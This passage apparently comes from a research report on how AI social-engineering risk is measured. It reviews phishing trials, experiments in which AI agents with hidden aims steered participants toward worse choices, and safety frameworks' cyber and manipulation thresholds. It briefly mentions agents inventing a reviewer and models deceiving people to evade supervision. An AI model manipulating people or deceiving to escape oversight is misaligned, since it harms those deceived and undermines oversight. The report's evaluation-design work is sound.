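For passwords, a much older trial without AI is more informative. In *Social Phishing* (2007), Jagatic and colleagues emailed students at Indiana University and counted those who entered their real university password on an outside page. The share was 72% when the email seemed to come from a friend and 16% when it seemed to come from an unknown person at the university. Both groups saw a false sender, so the 56-point difference measures the effect of using a friend's identity. The same percentages may not hold today, but a trial of AI-written emails could use the same design.

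Companies also test their own staff, and their results are far lower. *2026 Verizon DBIR* (Ucar, 2026) quotes Verizon's finding that the median click rate was 1.4% in simulated email campaigns and close to 2% in campaigns by phone and text message. Ucar, who runs a company that sells such simulations and supplied data to Verizon, concludes that the median employee is about 40% more likely to fall for a phone call. The figures can't support that conclusion, because they compare campaigns rather than employees, the phone and text figure comes from only 35 campaigns, and the gap is about 0.6 percentage points. They also measure clicks, which are little guide to whether a clerk would reset a password during a call.

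The stage a trial measures can change which email it ranks as more dangerous. Suppose two emails each go to 100 people. The first gets 50 people to click and 5 to enter a password, while the second gets 20 to click and 10 to enter a password. A trial that records only clicks would rank the first as more dangerous, although the second gives an attacker twice as many passwords.

### Experiments on opinions and choices

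Researchers who test AI manipulation usually measure changes in what people think or choose. In *Human Decision-Making Is Susceptible to AI-Driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour and colleagues randomly assigned 233 people to talk to one of three AI agents about financial or emotional decisions, such as what to buy or how to handle a conflict. One agent was meant to help, another had a hidden aim of steering people towards a worse option, and the third had the same hidden aim plus a list of psychological tactics.

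| Agent | Shifted towards the worse option, financial decisions | Shifted towards the worse option, emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The agents with a hidden aim clearly had an effect, and the list of tactics added nothing to it. More than a third of the helpful agent's users also moved towards a worse financial option. Without that group for comparison, a reader might attribute all of the 62.3% to manipulation.

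Google DeepMind's much larger study of harmful manipulation, by Akbulut and colleagues, had participants in the United States, Britain and India discuss public policy, finance or health with a model. The model changed some people's beliefs and behaviour, but the results varied by topic and country. Success at steering investment choices is therefore weak evidence that a model can steer health decisions, and even weaker evidence that it can manipulate help desk staff.

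The people in these experiments were entitled to make the choices they made. Someone who picks the worse of two products after a misleading conversation has been harmed, but hasn't released anything to someone with no right to it. A clerk has a procedure to follow and may need a code or a manager's approval before acting, so a caller without them may fail even if the clerk likes them.

The participants also started out trusting the assistant, which seemed to be on their side as they discussed a problem, whereas a caller to a help desk must first establish who they are. An agent can also steer a choice by flattery or by leaving out good options, without saying anything false.

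Conversely, a model could do badly in a persuasion experiment and still be good at impersonation, because an impostor with the right employee number hardly needs to be persuasive. Estimates of social engineering risk based on these experiments could therefore be too high for some models and too low for others.

### Where safety frameworks put the risk

Safety frameworks set out which dangerous abilities a developer should test for and what should happen if a model has them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act, lists cyber offence and harmful manipulation as separate risks. Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or people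 who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

A deceptive call to a help-desk clerk does not target a large population or, in most companies, a high-stakes decision-maker, so the code would cover it mainly as a step in a large cyberattack. The same lie could count as manipulation if it were told to a minister.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. The framework's cyber threshold covers models that can substantially help with high-impact attacks. The ability to get past help desks by phone could contribute to reaching either threshold, but neither requires testing for this ability.

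OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as its own category. The April 2025 version dropped that category and left persuasion to usage policies, rules for how models should behave, and investigations of misuse. It kept cybersecurity as a category, with a threshold that includes automating complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Such an operation might well begin with social engineering, such as a deceptive phone call.

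| Framework | Under cyber risk | Under manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | A deceptive call that enables a large-scale attack | Deception of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A deceptive call that substantially helps a high-impact attack | Systematic changes in belief and behaviour in high-stakes situations |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A deceptive call within an automated operation | No tracked category |

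As defined in safety frameworks, then, cyber risk covers the most serious cases, but there is a gap in testing. Developers usually measure cyber ability with hacking puzzles and simulated networks that include no people to deceive. They measure manipulation with conversations about opinions and choices, where there is no protected information or access to obtain. A model could therefore be very good at impersonating employees without either kind of test revealing it. In the AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, the invented reviewer came to light only because the agents could reach real developers.

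Ordinary fraud can also fall below the thresholds because each case is small. Losses in complaints to the FBI about fake technical support averaged about $45,000 and totaled $2.1 billion in 2025. Losses from all internet crime reported to the FBI that year were about $21 billion. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A developer could follow the framework and still release a model that made this kind of fraud much cheaper. That may be a reasonable limit for a framework about catastrophes, but other safeguards then have to deal with the fraud.

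If a model deceives someone without instructions to do so, the case may belong under a third heading, loss of control, which the EU code lists as a separate risk. A model that misleads people to get around their supervision would fit there. A clerk who is lied to over the phone needs the same protection whether a criminal or the model chose the lie.

A direct test would have AI callers phone trained clerks at a mock help desk that uses a written procedure and invented accounts. Some callers would claim to own the account they want reset, and others would ask for the same reset without that claim. Researchers would count completed resets, and could add human callers to see whether AI made a difference.
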